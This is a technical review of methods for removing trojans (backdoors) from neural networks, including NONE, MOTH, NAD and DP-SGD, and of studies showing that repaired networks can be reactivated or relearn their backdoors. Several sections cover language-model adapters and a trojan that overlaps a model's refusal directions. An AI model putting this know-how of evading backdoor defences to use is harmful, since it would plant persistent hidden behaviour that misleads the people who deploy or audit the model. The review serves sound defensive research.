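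Fine-Pruning (2018) is one of three well-known methods that repair a trained network using a small set of clean images. It runs these images through the network, deletes the neurons that activate least, and then fine-tunes the remaining weights. It assumes that an injected trojan depends on neurons that are mostly inactive until the trigger appears.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP (2021), targets neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes rather than neurons that are rarely active. To find them, it changes the neurons' weights slightly in whatever way most increases the error on clean pictures. In a network with a planted trojan, small changes to the right neurons can produce the target label even without the trigger, and ANP deletes those neurons.

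Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD (2021), retrains a network without deleting any part of it. It first fine-tunes a copy on clean pictures, which usually weakens the trojan a little. It then trains the original to classify the clean pictures correctly while matching the copy's attention maps, which show where in a picture each layer responds most strongly.

All three methods use clean pictures to determine what the network should keep. This may protect a natural trojan, and an invented network with three neurons that add to the score for "frog" shows why.

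| What the neuron detects | Average activation on clean pictures | Activation with planted square | Activation with natural patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green skin | 1.6 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| Mottled texture | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 |
| White square | 0.01 | 6.0 | 0 |

Fine-Pruning deletes the third neuron, so the planted square stops working. The natural patch works through the first two neurons. The network needs these to recognise real frogs, so pruning keeps them, and fine-tuning on clean frog images may even strengthen them.

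Tao and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning hardly removed natural trojans from CIFAR-10 networks, and they observed similar results with ANP and NAD. Their explanation is that these methods remove abnormal behaviour while preserving normal behaviour, but natural trojans come from low-level features that the network learned from normal data.

NAD is also unreliable against injected trojans. *Neural Network Trojans Analysis and Mitigation from the Input Domain* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of *Training with More Confidence*, tested NAD on 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network. NAD lowered the average attack success rate from 93.34% to 34.08%, but the results depended heavily on the network. For a single-target patch on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after NAD was 1.28% in ResNet18, 52.97% in NiN and 98.71% in VGG16. A failure on a natural trojan in VGG16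 would therefore be little evidence about natural trojans in particular.

### How NONE trains a network

Wang and colleagues ran these tests to compare existing defences with their own method, NONE, which tries to stop a network from learning trojans. The method is based on their hyperplane theorem and their view that trojans depend on neurons behaving linearly. The user must control the training, which runs in a loop, and have the full training set, which may contain poisoned pictures.

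1. Train the network in the usual way and record every neuron's activation on every training picture.
2. Flag the neurons that look compromised.
3. For each flagged neuron, split the recorded activations into a lower and a higher group. The split goes where the groups are tightest relative to the distance between them.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the lower group, and discard every picture in the higher group that is at least three standard deviations from that mean.
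5. Reset the flagged neurons to fresh random weights.
6. Train again on the remaining pictures, and repeat until the training budget runs out.

Suppose the lower group for one neuron has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A stamped picture with an activation of 4.1 is 12 standard deviations above the mean, so NONE discards it. An unusual but clean picture with an activation of 3.0 is more than eight above, and NONE discards that too. The method may therefore lose some rare clean examples, which matters most for small datasets. (Wang and colleagues write that three standard deviations should cover 95% of ordinary cases. For a bell curve the figure is 99.7%.)

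The reset in step 5 is needed because the network has already learned the trojan by the time NONE discards the poisoned pictures. Training on clean pictures alone might leave the responsible neurons almost unchanged, since those pictures hardly activate them.

### Which neurons NONE flags

Step 2 is the least clear part of the method. The printed algorithm flags a neuron if P(A ≥ 0) ≥ 0.95, where A is its activation. This means the activation is zero or positive on at least 95% of the training pictures.

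Taken literally, this test would not single out a typical trojan neuron. If A is the sum before ReLU and 5% of the training pictures carry the trigger, then for a neuron that responds only to the trigger, A is positive on about 5% of the pictures, far below the threshold. If A is the output after ReLU, it is never negative, so every neuron passes.

In the appendix, however, NONE doesn't use a fixed threshold but ranks the neurons in each layer by how often their activations are above 0, and resets the top 3%. A neuron that responds only to the trigger would still rank near the bottom.

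Wang and colleagues also describe an alternative implementation that makes more sense. It forms one group of pictures with an output probability below 0.1 and another with that probability above 0.9, then flags the neurons whose activations differ most between the two groups. A trojan neuron could rank high, because stamped pictures tend to produce a strong activation and a confident answer. The paper's explanation of the number 0.95 also fits this implementation, because it derives the number from a score for how well a neuron's activations separate into two groups.

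Anyone who programmed NONE from the printed condition might therefore build a different defence from the one that produced the published results. If the working version picks neurons with two clearly separate levels of activation, its success shows that planted trojans produce such neurons, but it is weaker evidence for the theory that linearity causes trojans.

### Results on injected trojans

NONE lowered the average attack success rate in the 28 settings from 93.34% to 1.91%. Activation Clustering, used here to remove suspicious training images, left the average rate at 45.45%.

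The highest remaining attack success rates, between 6.55% and 8.31%, were for label-specific attacks on ImageNet-10. Ordinary mistakes, rather than a trojan, may account for some of this. The three networks misclassified 15–21% of clean pictures after NONE, and some of those errors would match the attacker's target by chance.

NONE also worked on triggers that change the whole picture. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, it left attack success rates of 0.69% for image warping, 0.93% for a blended pattern, 1.08% for faint stripes and 1.20% for a colour filter. The rate stayed below 3% whether the attacker had poisoned 0.5% or 20% of the data. On a larger dataset of 100,000 ImageNet pictures in 200 classes, NONE lowered the attack success rate from 99.65% to 1.98%, but it also reduced accuracy by 1.66 percentage points and lengthened training from 23.8 to 27.1 hours.

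Large solid patches were a different matter.

| Patch size on a 32 × 32 picture | Share of picture | Success without defence | Success with NONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.9% | 100% | 1.07% |
| 9 × 9 | 7.9% | 100% | 5.18% |
| 15 × 15 | 22% | 100% | 32.27% |
| 20 × 20 | 39% | 100% | 99.82% |

The largest patch covers 39% of the picture. Wang and colleagues describe it as covering almost all of the picture, and argue that this makes it easy to learn but also easy for a person to notice. Their explanation seems incomplete, because NONE removed filters and blended patterns, which cover the whole picture. A solid patch of this size might activate so many neurons that resetting 3% per layer isn't enough, but they did not test this.

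The share of each layer's neurons that NONE uses to decide which pictures to discard also matters, at least for label-specific trojans. With the top 10%, the label-specific attack on ResNet18 succeeded 1.04% of the time. This rose to 41.07% with the top 30% and 71.78% with all neurons. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to noise from the many ordinary neurons. They chose 10% as the default after seeing these results, so an owner with a different network can't be sure that 10% is safe. The single-target attack's success rate stayed near 1% whatever the share.

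### An attacker who hides the activations

NONE works only if pictures stamped with the trigger produce unusual activations. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested it on the VGG16 networks that they had trained, acting as the attacker, with a penalty on how much the trigger changed a picture's internal features. The defender had both the network and the training data.

| Weight of the penalty | Success before NONE | Success after NONE | Clean accuracy after NONE |
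|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | 67.89% | 88.48% |
| 0.001 | 99.97% | 76.78% | 87.92% |
| 0.01 | 99.91% | 86.20% | 86.50% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 94.92% | 85.71% |

NONE reduced the attack's success by about a third at the weakest penalty and barely reduced it at the strongest. NONE was designed for a weaker attacker, who can only poison data. An attacker cannot add the penalty if the defender trains the network from the start. But NONE may fail to clean a network that someone else trained.

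If a natural trojan's trigger works through features that clean pictures often activate, stamped and clean pictures may produce similar activations inside the network even without any penalty.

### Differentially private training

DP-SGD changes every training step, whether or not anything looks suspicious. It limits the length of each example's gradient, then adds random noise to the update. With a limit of 4, a gradient of (6, 8), whose length is 10, shrinks to (2.4, 3.2). Its original purpose is to stop a network from revealing individual training examples, but limiting each example's influence should also limit the influence of poisoned examples.

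Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of noise on trojans to more curved decision boundaries. Their evidence is an experiment on points in a plane and measurements by Tursynbek and colleagues, who found more curved boundaries in networks trained with DP-SGD. Neither group explains why noise makes boundaries more curved. A likely reason is that the boundary of a ReLU network bends where a neuron switches on or off. Ordinary training moves these switching points only when doing so reduces the error. Noise also moves them in directions that do not reduce the error, which leaves extra bends between and beyond the training examples.

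The results on real pictures don't support this account very well. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success for ResNet18 trained with DP-SGD.

| Dataset | Accuracy, single-target attack | Success, single-target attack | Accuracy, label-specific attack | Success, label-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.31% | 0.13% | 96.81% | 0.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.29% | 99.99% | 52.19% | 12.17% |
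| GTSRB | 55.73% | 90.88% | 60.59% | 6.61% |
| ImageNet-10 | 40.31% | 29.58% | 44.59% | 7.95% |

DP-SGD worked well on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by more than 40 points and left the single-target trojan intact. If the boundary became more curved there too, that didn't break the trojan. The attacker had poisoned 2,500 pictures. Their gradients, though limited in size, still push in the same direction, while the random noise tends to cancel out over many updates.

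DP-SGD probably stopped the label-specific trojans by stopping the network from learning its ordinary task, so the low success of these attacks is a weaker result than it appears. A network that recognises only half of the clean pictures often can't produce the correct target. DP-SGD's average of 30.32% over all 28 settings is slightly better than NAD's, but it doesn't show this damage to ordinary learning.

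### NONE on natural trojans

In the four settings where Wang and colleagues had found strong natural triggers, two with CIFAR-10 and two with traffic signs, NONE lowered the average success rate from about 71.5% to 40.8%, which is still high enough to be dangerous. The corresponding rate for injected trojans was far lower, at 1.91%.

The improvement was also uneven. NONE lowered the average from 80% to about 33% in the two CIFAR-10 networks. The overall mean implies a smaller drop in the two traffic-sign networks, from 63% to about 49%.

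For the CIFAR-10 networks, it is possible to set the results on natural trojans beside those on a planted single-target patch.

| Defence | NiN, injected | NiN, natural | VGG16, injected | VGG16, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None applied | 100% | 87.62% | 100% | 71.88% |
| DP-SGD | 93.01% | 87.22% | 99.32% | 63.58% |
| NAD | 52.97% | 88.10% | 98.71% | 72.76% |
| Activation Clustering | 100% | 88.28% | 99.84% | 66.67% |
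| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 100% | 86.33% | 100% | 72.32% |
| NONE | 2.32% | 34.21% | 4.91% | 31.49% |

Except for NONE, the defences had almost no effect on the natural trojans. But they also mostly failed on the injected patch in the same two networks, so the table doesn't show that natural trojans are harder for them to remove. The only informative case among them is NAD on NiN, where it roughly halved the success of the injected patch but didn't affect the natural trojan. ResNet18 would have been a better choice for this comparison, because NAD and Anti-Backdoor Learning removed the injected patch from it.

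NONE almost eliminated the injected patch in both networks but left about a third of pictures vulnerable to natural triggers. One probable reason is that a clean training set has no stamped pictures to discard. NONE can still reset neurons and remove unusual clean pictures, but the network then trains again on nearly the same data and can relearn the same features. Running NONE once with only the resets and once with only the discarding would show which produces the improvement.

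In a separate test without any attack, NONE lowered clean accuracy by about 2.1 points on average over nine networks. The loss was 0.02 to 0.59 points on GTSRB traffic signs, 0.91 to 1.62 on CIFAR-10 and 4.16 to 5.43 on ImageNet-10. Wang and colleagues conclude that NONE generally doesn't greatly reduce the accuracy of clean networks.

The natural-trojan test also used clean training data. Undefended NiN and VGG16 each have exactly the same accuracy in both tests, but their accuracies with NONE differ between the tests.

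| Network on clean CIFAR-10 | Undefended | NONE, cost test | NONE, natural-trojan test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 91.02% | 89.40% | 86.94% |
| VGG16 | 90.78% | 89.62% | 81.83% |

VGG16 lost 1.16 points of accuracy in one test and 8.95 in the other, so the reduction in natural trojans did not come from the same runs as the small loss of accuracy. Perhaps Wang and colleagues used stronger settings for natural trojans, such as resetting more neurons. If so, a model's owner has to choose between a small loss of accuracy and a useful reduction in natural trojans, and it is unclear how well the weaker settings work against natural trojans.

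### Hardening by class distance

Model hardening finds a trigger, stamps it on clean pictures and trains the network to give those pictures their correct labels. This teaches the network that the trigger is not evidence for the target class. The method doesn't require searching for suspicious neurons, as pruning does, or for suspicious pictures.

MOTH, a hardening method that Tao and others published in 2022, relies on the distance between classes. The distance from cats to dogs is roughly the size of the smallest single trigger that makes the network classify most cats as dogs. It differs from a margin, which is measured for a single picture. No small trigger works on all the cats if their margins are large, or if their margins are small but in different directions. When the class distance is short, one small change works on most of the class, which makes a trojan possible.

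In a hypothetical example, the distance from cats to dogs is 9 pixels and from cats to trucks is 40. MOTH generates the 9-pixel trigger, stamps it on cat images and trains the network to classify them as cats. The next search might find a different trigger of 14 pixels, which MOTH also uses for training. If hardening succeeds, the distance from cats to dogs gets closer to the distance from cats to trucks, and no small patch makes the network misclassify most cats.

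The search has to run during training because each update can change which trigger is smallest. This takes a lot of compute for networks with many classes. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have 999,000, so hardening every pair is infeasible.

This procedure does not depend on the trigger's origin. According to Tao and colleagues, MOTH can eliminate both injected and natural patch trojans. It could also make trigger search a better test for tampering, because if a supplier hardens clean networks before release, those networks should have fewer small natural triggers that cause false alarms.

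### The trial on different kinds of trigger

Tao and colleagues tested whether hardening a network against one kind of trigger protects it against others. They kept the training procedure of MOTH, which was designed for simple patches, but replaced its trigger generator with their own. They hardened one copy of a CIFAR-10 network with natural patches and another with natural feature-space triggers, then searched each copy again for six types of natural trigger.

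| | Original | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature-space triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic patch | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware pattern | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite (half of another picture) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Generated style (DFST) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

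Hardening a network with patches reduced the success rate of patches from 94.99% to 26.93%. It worked even better against dynamic patches, which were not used in training, so the network had learned more than to ignore particular patches in particular places. It gave much weaker protection against filters and generated styles. Hardening with feature-space triggers protected better against filters and generated styles than against patches.

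Tao and colleagues take this as support for their classification of triggers, since hardening works best within a class, though it also helps across classes. Patch hardening lowered the success rate of generated styles by 16.6 points, and feature-space hardening lowered that of dynamic patches by 22.5 points, so the two kinds of natural trigger seem to exploit some of the same features. The trial didn't harden one network with both methods, so it is unclear whether their benefits and drawbacks would add up.

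Composite triggers still worked every time after hardening. Tao and colleagues suggest that these triggers don't rely on the low-level features that hardening removes. This need not count as a failure of hardening, since it is doubtful that composite triggers are natural trojans.

Patch hardening reduced accuracy by 2.03 percentage points and feature-space hardening by 1.05. Tao and colleagues describe the loss as less than 2%, which slightly understates the result for patch hardening. Both losses are still small compared with the almost 20 points lost by their most strongly adversarially trained ImageNet network.

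Patch hardening looks better than NONE on these numbers, because it reduced the success rate of natural patches to a similar level and lost less accuracy than NONE, which lost 4 to 9 points on CIFAR-10. But the two trials used different networks and trigger sizes, and the hardening trial covered only one network. It also didn't include faint noise, blended patterns or reflections, which had high success rates in clean networks.

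### Masking the trigger in the input

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and cover up the trigger. PatchCleanser places a black mask at each position on the picture in turn and records the network's prediction each time. If all the predictions agree, it accepts that prediction. Otherwise, it adds a second mask to the masked pictures and compares the predictions again. The method can certify, or guarantee, the correct prediction if some mask covers the whole trigger and the network can still recognise the rest of the picture.

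In principle, this works equally well for planted and natural patches, but Tao and colleagues found certified robustness close to 0% for four types of natural trigger: patches, dynamic patches, faint changes to the whole picture and feature-space triggers. The last two results are expected, because no small mask can cover a change that affects every pixel.

The result for patches needs another explanation. Tao and colleagues point out that natural triggers may spread over a large area, because their search limits how many pixels it changes but doesn't require them to be adjacent. Covering a scattered trigger takes a large mask, which can change the model's answer on a clean picture. Repeating the test with natural patches confined to a small square would show whether scattering fully explains the result.

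### Mitigation in TrojAI

TrojAI's removal phase had a stricter aim than most of these trials, because teams had to remove a trojan while changing the network's accuracy as little as possible, so that its owner could still use it. Reese and colleagues divide the approaches into rejecting suspicious inputs, purifying inputs and correcting the model, and treat certified methods separately. STRIP rejects suspicious inputs, while pruning and hardening correct the model.

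They conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved scientific problem. The methods explored in the programme can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that a repaired network is clean. This is true even for planted trojans, where evaluators know the trigger and can test whether it still works. The owner of a network with natural trojans doesn't know all the triggers, and a low success rate for those found in one search doesn't rule out others.

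TrojAI also focused on finished networks, because organisations often get them from suppliers without seeing the training data or controlling the training. The same lack of access rules out the NONE method for most downloaded networks, despite its strong results on injected trojans. Fine-Pruning, ANP, NAD and MOTH need only the network and some clean pictures, but of these four, only MOTH has good results on natural trojans.

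## Tests of what remains after removal

Most removal trials measure success with the attacker's own trigger. A repaired network can stop responding to that trigger and still have most of the trojan. In a hypothetical network, an internal feature h equals 4a + 3b, where a is 1 if the picture contains a white square and b is 1 if it contains a blue speckle. The network adds 2h points to "frog". On a truck picture where "truck" leads "frog" by 5 points, the square adds 8 points and the speckle adds 6, so either one changes the answer to "frog". A repair that trains the network not to respond to the square changes the 4 to 0. The square's success rate falls to zero, but the speckle still works because h still adds points to "frog".

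In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) made alternative triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the original trigger or seeing the training data. They generated adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person picked colours or cropped pieces from these to use as triggers. They conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, since anyone with access to it can find a trigger that works. This may hold for trojans planted by ordinary data poisoning, but it can't hold for every trojan, because the cryptographic ones of Goldwasser and colleagues can't be used without the key.

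### The backdoor direction

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether alternative triggers survive a repair. They start by measuring what the original trigger does in feature space. They take pictures that the network classifies correctly, record the features with and without the trigger, and average each set. The backdoor direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

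d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

If the clean average is (1, 2, 0) and the triggered average is (1, 5, 4), the difference is (0, 3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Karayalcin and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity in vision transformers, but they don't offer it as a defence, because a defender wouldn't know the trigger.

To check that d matters, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures along d by hand. When they moved the features 60% as far as the real trigger does, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90%. At the full distance, it reached nearly 100%.

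### Must alternative triggers exist?

Abad and colleagues say they prove that alternative triggers are inevitable. Their argument assumes that, after most small random changes, a picture with the trigger keeps the target label and a clean picture keeps its correct label.

These assumptions seem to conflict when the trigger is small, because removing it is then a small change that restores the correct label. Abad and colleagues avoid the conflict by requiring only that *most* small changes be harmless. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the change that removes the trigger is a rare exception.

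Robustness alone gives only slightly noisy copies of the original trigger. For triggers that look different, the argument continues as follows.

1. The trigger shifts the features of each picture by some vector, and most of these vectors point roughly along d.
2. The last layer gives d a large weight for the target label, so a shift along d raises that label's score.
3. The network compresses many pixel values into fewer features, so many different pixel changes produce a similar shift.
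4. Some of those changes should therefore work as triggers too.

Because the network compresses its input, many different triggers can produce the same features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the feature layer has 512. If the map between them were linear, the pixels could change in at least 2,560 independent directions without changing the features, and adding any of these changes to a trigger would give another trigger.

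But this argument is an interpretation rather than a proof, because Abad and colleagues assume the first step and support the second with an experiment. It doesn't guarantee that the other pixel changes are small, or that any single one works on most pictures. It also applies to clean networks, since they too have directions in feature space that raise the score for "frog", and many pixel changes produce a shift along those directions.

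### Results after three defences

Abad and colleagues planted trojans in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They used four attacks: a BadNets patch, a cartoon blended into the picture, image warping (WaNet), and an "input-aware" trigger that a second network generates for each picture. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training data.

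Their search for alternative triggers is an ordinary adversarial search, except that it rewards a picture for having features far along d as well as for receiving the target label. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, which is 32 on a scale of 255 in the main experiment.

They applied three defences. NAD is the distillation method, and BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons. Trigger unlearning trains the network on pictures that carry the original trigger but have their correct labels. The table gives success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

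| Planted trojan | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues write that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence has reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. None of the results for BAN or NAD is that high, so the claim can apply only to unlearning. Unlearning brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance for every attack except the input-aware one, and alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

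Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning the alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets, WaNet and blended networks still gave the target label more than 95% of the time for the same triggers used in the unlearning. They conclude that a defence must remove the whole backdoor region in feature space, because other triggers can still work after one is suppressed.

### A leftover trojan or a natural weakness?

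These results show that the repaired networks are easy to push towards the target label, but not that the planted trojan is the reason.

Part of the problem is how Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region. They first describe it as part of the target label's region but later define it as the whole region. Under the later definition, both adversarial examples that the model assigns the target label and ordinary photographs of the target class have "activated the backdoor".

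The reward for moving along d was meant to rule out unrelated weaknesses, but it didn't make the search more successful. On ResNet-18 with the same pixel limit, an ordinary targeted search did at least as well in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. It averaged 98.3% on CIFAR-10, against 97.9% for the guided search, and 89.1% against 86.7% on TinyImageNet. The guided search did produce features further along d, as expected given its reward. Since d points towards a higher score for the target label, almost any successful attack on that label might move features partly along it. Comparing d with the direction from the average picture to the average member of the target class would show how much of d is specific to the trojan.

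Abad and colleagues left out one control, a search for triggers in clean networks. They tested clean networks only with the original trigger patterns, which succeeded at about the rate of chance. This shows that a clean network ignores a patch it has never seen, but it does not confirm their claim that clean networks have "no inherent backdoor region", because finding a natural trigger takes a search.

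The alternative triggers also varied between pictures, because the search computed a new change for each one. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a single change that works on many pictures to future work. Tao and colleagues define a trojan as having one trigger that works on most inputs. By this definition, Abad and colleagues found targeted adversarial examples after applying the defences, rather than trojans. The failure of unlearning is consistent with this interpretation, because a few rounds of training on a fixed set of adversarial examples often give little protection against new ones.

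### Reactivation with one fixed change

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again after a defence. They used the same change for every picture. They then repeated the search on clean networks.

They also measured how much of the backdoor remains inside the network, using a "backdoor existence coefficient". They identified the neurons that the trigger affects most in the poisoned network, then measured how similar those neurons' activations on triggered pictures were in the poisoned and repaired networks. They rescaled this similarity so that the poisoned network scores 1 and a clean network scores 0, and averaged the scores over the layers. If a layer's similarity to the poisoned network is 0.7 for the repaired network and 0.2 for the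 clean one, its score is (0.7 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.63.

The coefficient stayed high in many repaired networks whose original trigger hardly worked any more. But a repaired network starts from the poisoned network's weights, so the two should be similar even in neurons unrelated to the trojan. Computing the coefficient for those neurons too would show how much of the similarity comes from a leftover trojan. The trojan was usually easier to reactivate in networks with higher coefficients, which suggests that the coefficient does partly measure what remains of it.

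The next table gives the success of reactivation when the attacker can see the weights, averaged over all attacks and defences.

| Network and data | Clean networks | Repaired networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 points |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 points |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 points |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 points |
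| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 17.59 points |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that repaired networks are more fragile than clean ones, and the differences between them support this. But clean networks reach more than three-quarters of the 79.31% figure, so without the column for clean networks, a reader would mistake the whole figure for a sign of surviving trojans.

When the attacker could only submit pictures and read the scores, the difference on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 almost disappeared (59.93% for repaired networks and 56.98% for clean ones). For three of the six defences (NAD, SAU and FST), the repaired networks were harder to attack than the clean ones. The average for repaired networks also includes some where the defence had failed outright. The repair based on Neural Cleanse, for example, left four of the seven original triggers working at least 97% of the time.

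This control is also relevant to the experiment by Abad and colleagues. A single fixed change of at most 0.05 per pixel (about 13 on the 255 scale) succeeded against clean CIFAR-10 networks 85% of the time. A search that can compute a separate change for each picture should do at least as well at the same limit, so success rates of 63–87% after a defence are not, on their own, evidence of a surviving trojan.

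### How quickly a network relearns

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for traces of the trojan by briefly retraining repaired networks on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. They reasoned that if the trojan were gone, a repaired network would learn it no faster than a clean one.

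All the standard defences failed this test. Attack success rates recovered to an average of about 82% after the pruning method ANP and 85% after FST, a fine-tuning method. After the same retraining, the rates stayed low in clean networks and in networks that Min and colleagues had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, a method they call exact purification. These two controls make the result better evidence of a leftover trojan than a successful adversarial search would be.

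To explain the difference, they mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the poisoned one. With standard defences, the attack's success rate rose above 20% once the poisoned weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the poisoned weights made up over 80%. The standard defences had apparently left the weights too close to those of the poisoned network.

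Retraining requires access to the weights, so Min and colleagues also developed an attack that adds a computed change to each picture. The first version also worked on clean networks, which they attributed to ordinary adversarial weakness. They then added a penalty for success on the exactly purified network, which stood in for a clean one. With the penalty, the attack raised success on repaired networks by 66 points on average and rarely worked on clean ones, which suggests to them that the changes are not typical adversarial perturbations. But the penalty selects changes that fail on clean-like networks, so it partly explains why they rarely work on clean ones. Running the penalised search against a second clean network would show whether it can also find changes specific to a network that never had a trojan.

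Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, show that the result depends on how long the retraining lasts. They studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. They repaired poisoned adapters by removing the trigger's direction from the weights, then retrained them on five poisoned examples.

| Starting point | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
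|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired adapter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base model that never had a trojan | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter trained only on clean data | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Fu and Gao's stronger repair | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |

The relearning test separates the repaired adapter from the base model perfectly after one training pass, but it can't separate them after two, because five examples are then enough to plant the trojan in the base model as well. A relearning test therefore needs a clean model for comparison at every stage. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a similar test, in which models repaired with older defences returned to high attack success rates after retraining on as few as 50 poisoned samples, while models repaired with the new defence resisted longer. It compares only models that had been poisoned, so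 it can't show whether the new defence makes a model as resistant to relearning as a clean one.

The 25% is also less certain because it comes from only 12 prompts. On 50 prompts with three random seeds, the stronger repair scored 43.3%. A model can also resist better than the base model without having less of a trojan left. Fu and Gao add weights that oppose the poisoned examples, which builds resistance to the trojan more than it removes it.

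### Stronger defences and their cost

In response to their findings, Min and colleagues proposed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which pushes the repaired weights further from the poisoned ones. On ResNet18 and CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, retraining after PAM restored the attack to an average success rate of only 4.55%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* retests PAM against ten attacks and proposes another defence, BI-BAU, which trains the network on altered pictures. These keep their original content, but their representations inside the network resemble those of triggered pictures. The averages are again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

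| Defence | Clean accuracy | Original trigger | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.32% | 97.00% | – |
| ANP | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| SAU | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% |
| BI-BAU | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% |

SAU beats PAM on the original trigger but does far worse after retraining, so ranking defences by the original trigger alone would be misleading. BI-BAU performs nearly as well as unlearning with the real trigger, but lowers accuracy by about six points. On a vision transformer with a blended trojan, it lowered accuracy by 22 points, from 95.32% to 73.03%.

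PAM's average of 45.18% is ten times what Min and colleagues reported. Harder attacks explain some of the difference, but even with the same type of network and dataset, retraining restored 58.10% of a BadNets trojan, compared with 3.90% in the earlier study. This is consistent with *SoK*, for which Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments, and found that a defence's effectiveness varies substantially with the evaluation setup.

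Even after unlearning with the real trigger, retraining brought the attack success rate back up to 70.80% in one network, whose trigger imitates a reflection. Either the unlearning was incomplete or that trigger is easy for any network to learn. The results table includes no clean network for comparison, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

According to *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a trojan's direction in a language model can overlap with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Simply deleting the trojan's direction then weakens those refusals, and an accuracy score could miss the damage.

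### What a removal test should report

A useful report gives the success rates of the original trigger and of new triggers found by searching the repaired network, the same rates for clean networks, and accuracy on clean inputs. Each new trigger should be the same for every input, and the search should use the same trigger size limit and the same effort for every network. The numbers below are invented.

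| | Poisoned | Repaired | Clean | Clean, after the same repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 100% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Best new patch for the target label | 100% | 70% | 68% | 40% |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 92% | 94% | 92% |

The repaired network scores 70%, and a clean network that has gone through the same repair scores 40%. The 30-point difference is the best estimate of what remains of the planted trojan. The 40% is a natural weakness that the owner may still want to fix. A test with the original trigger suggests that the repair fully succeeded. The 70% also looks harmless next to the score of an ordinary clean network, but that comparison is misleading because the repair lowers natural weaknesses too. A relearning test would add useful evidence if it reports each pass separately for the same networks.

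A comparison of repaired and clean networks should include several of each, because natural triggers vary between training runs. Someone who has downloaded a single network usually has no clean version to compare it with. They could instead run Neural Cleanse on the repaired network, but a natural trojan can still cause a false alarm.
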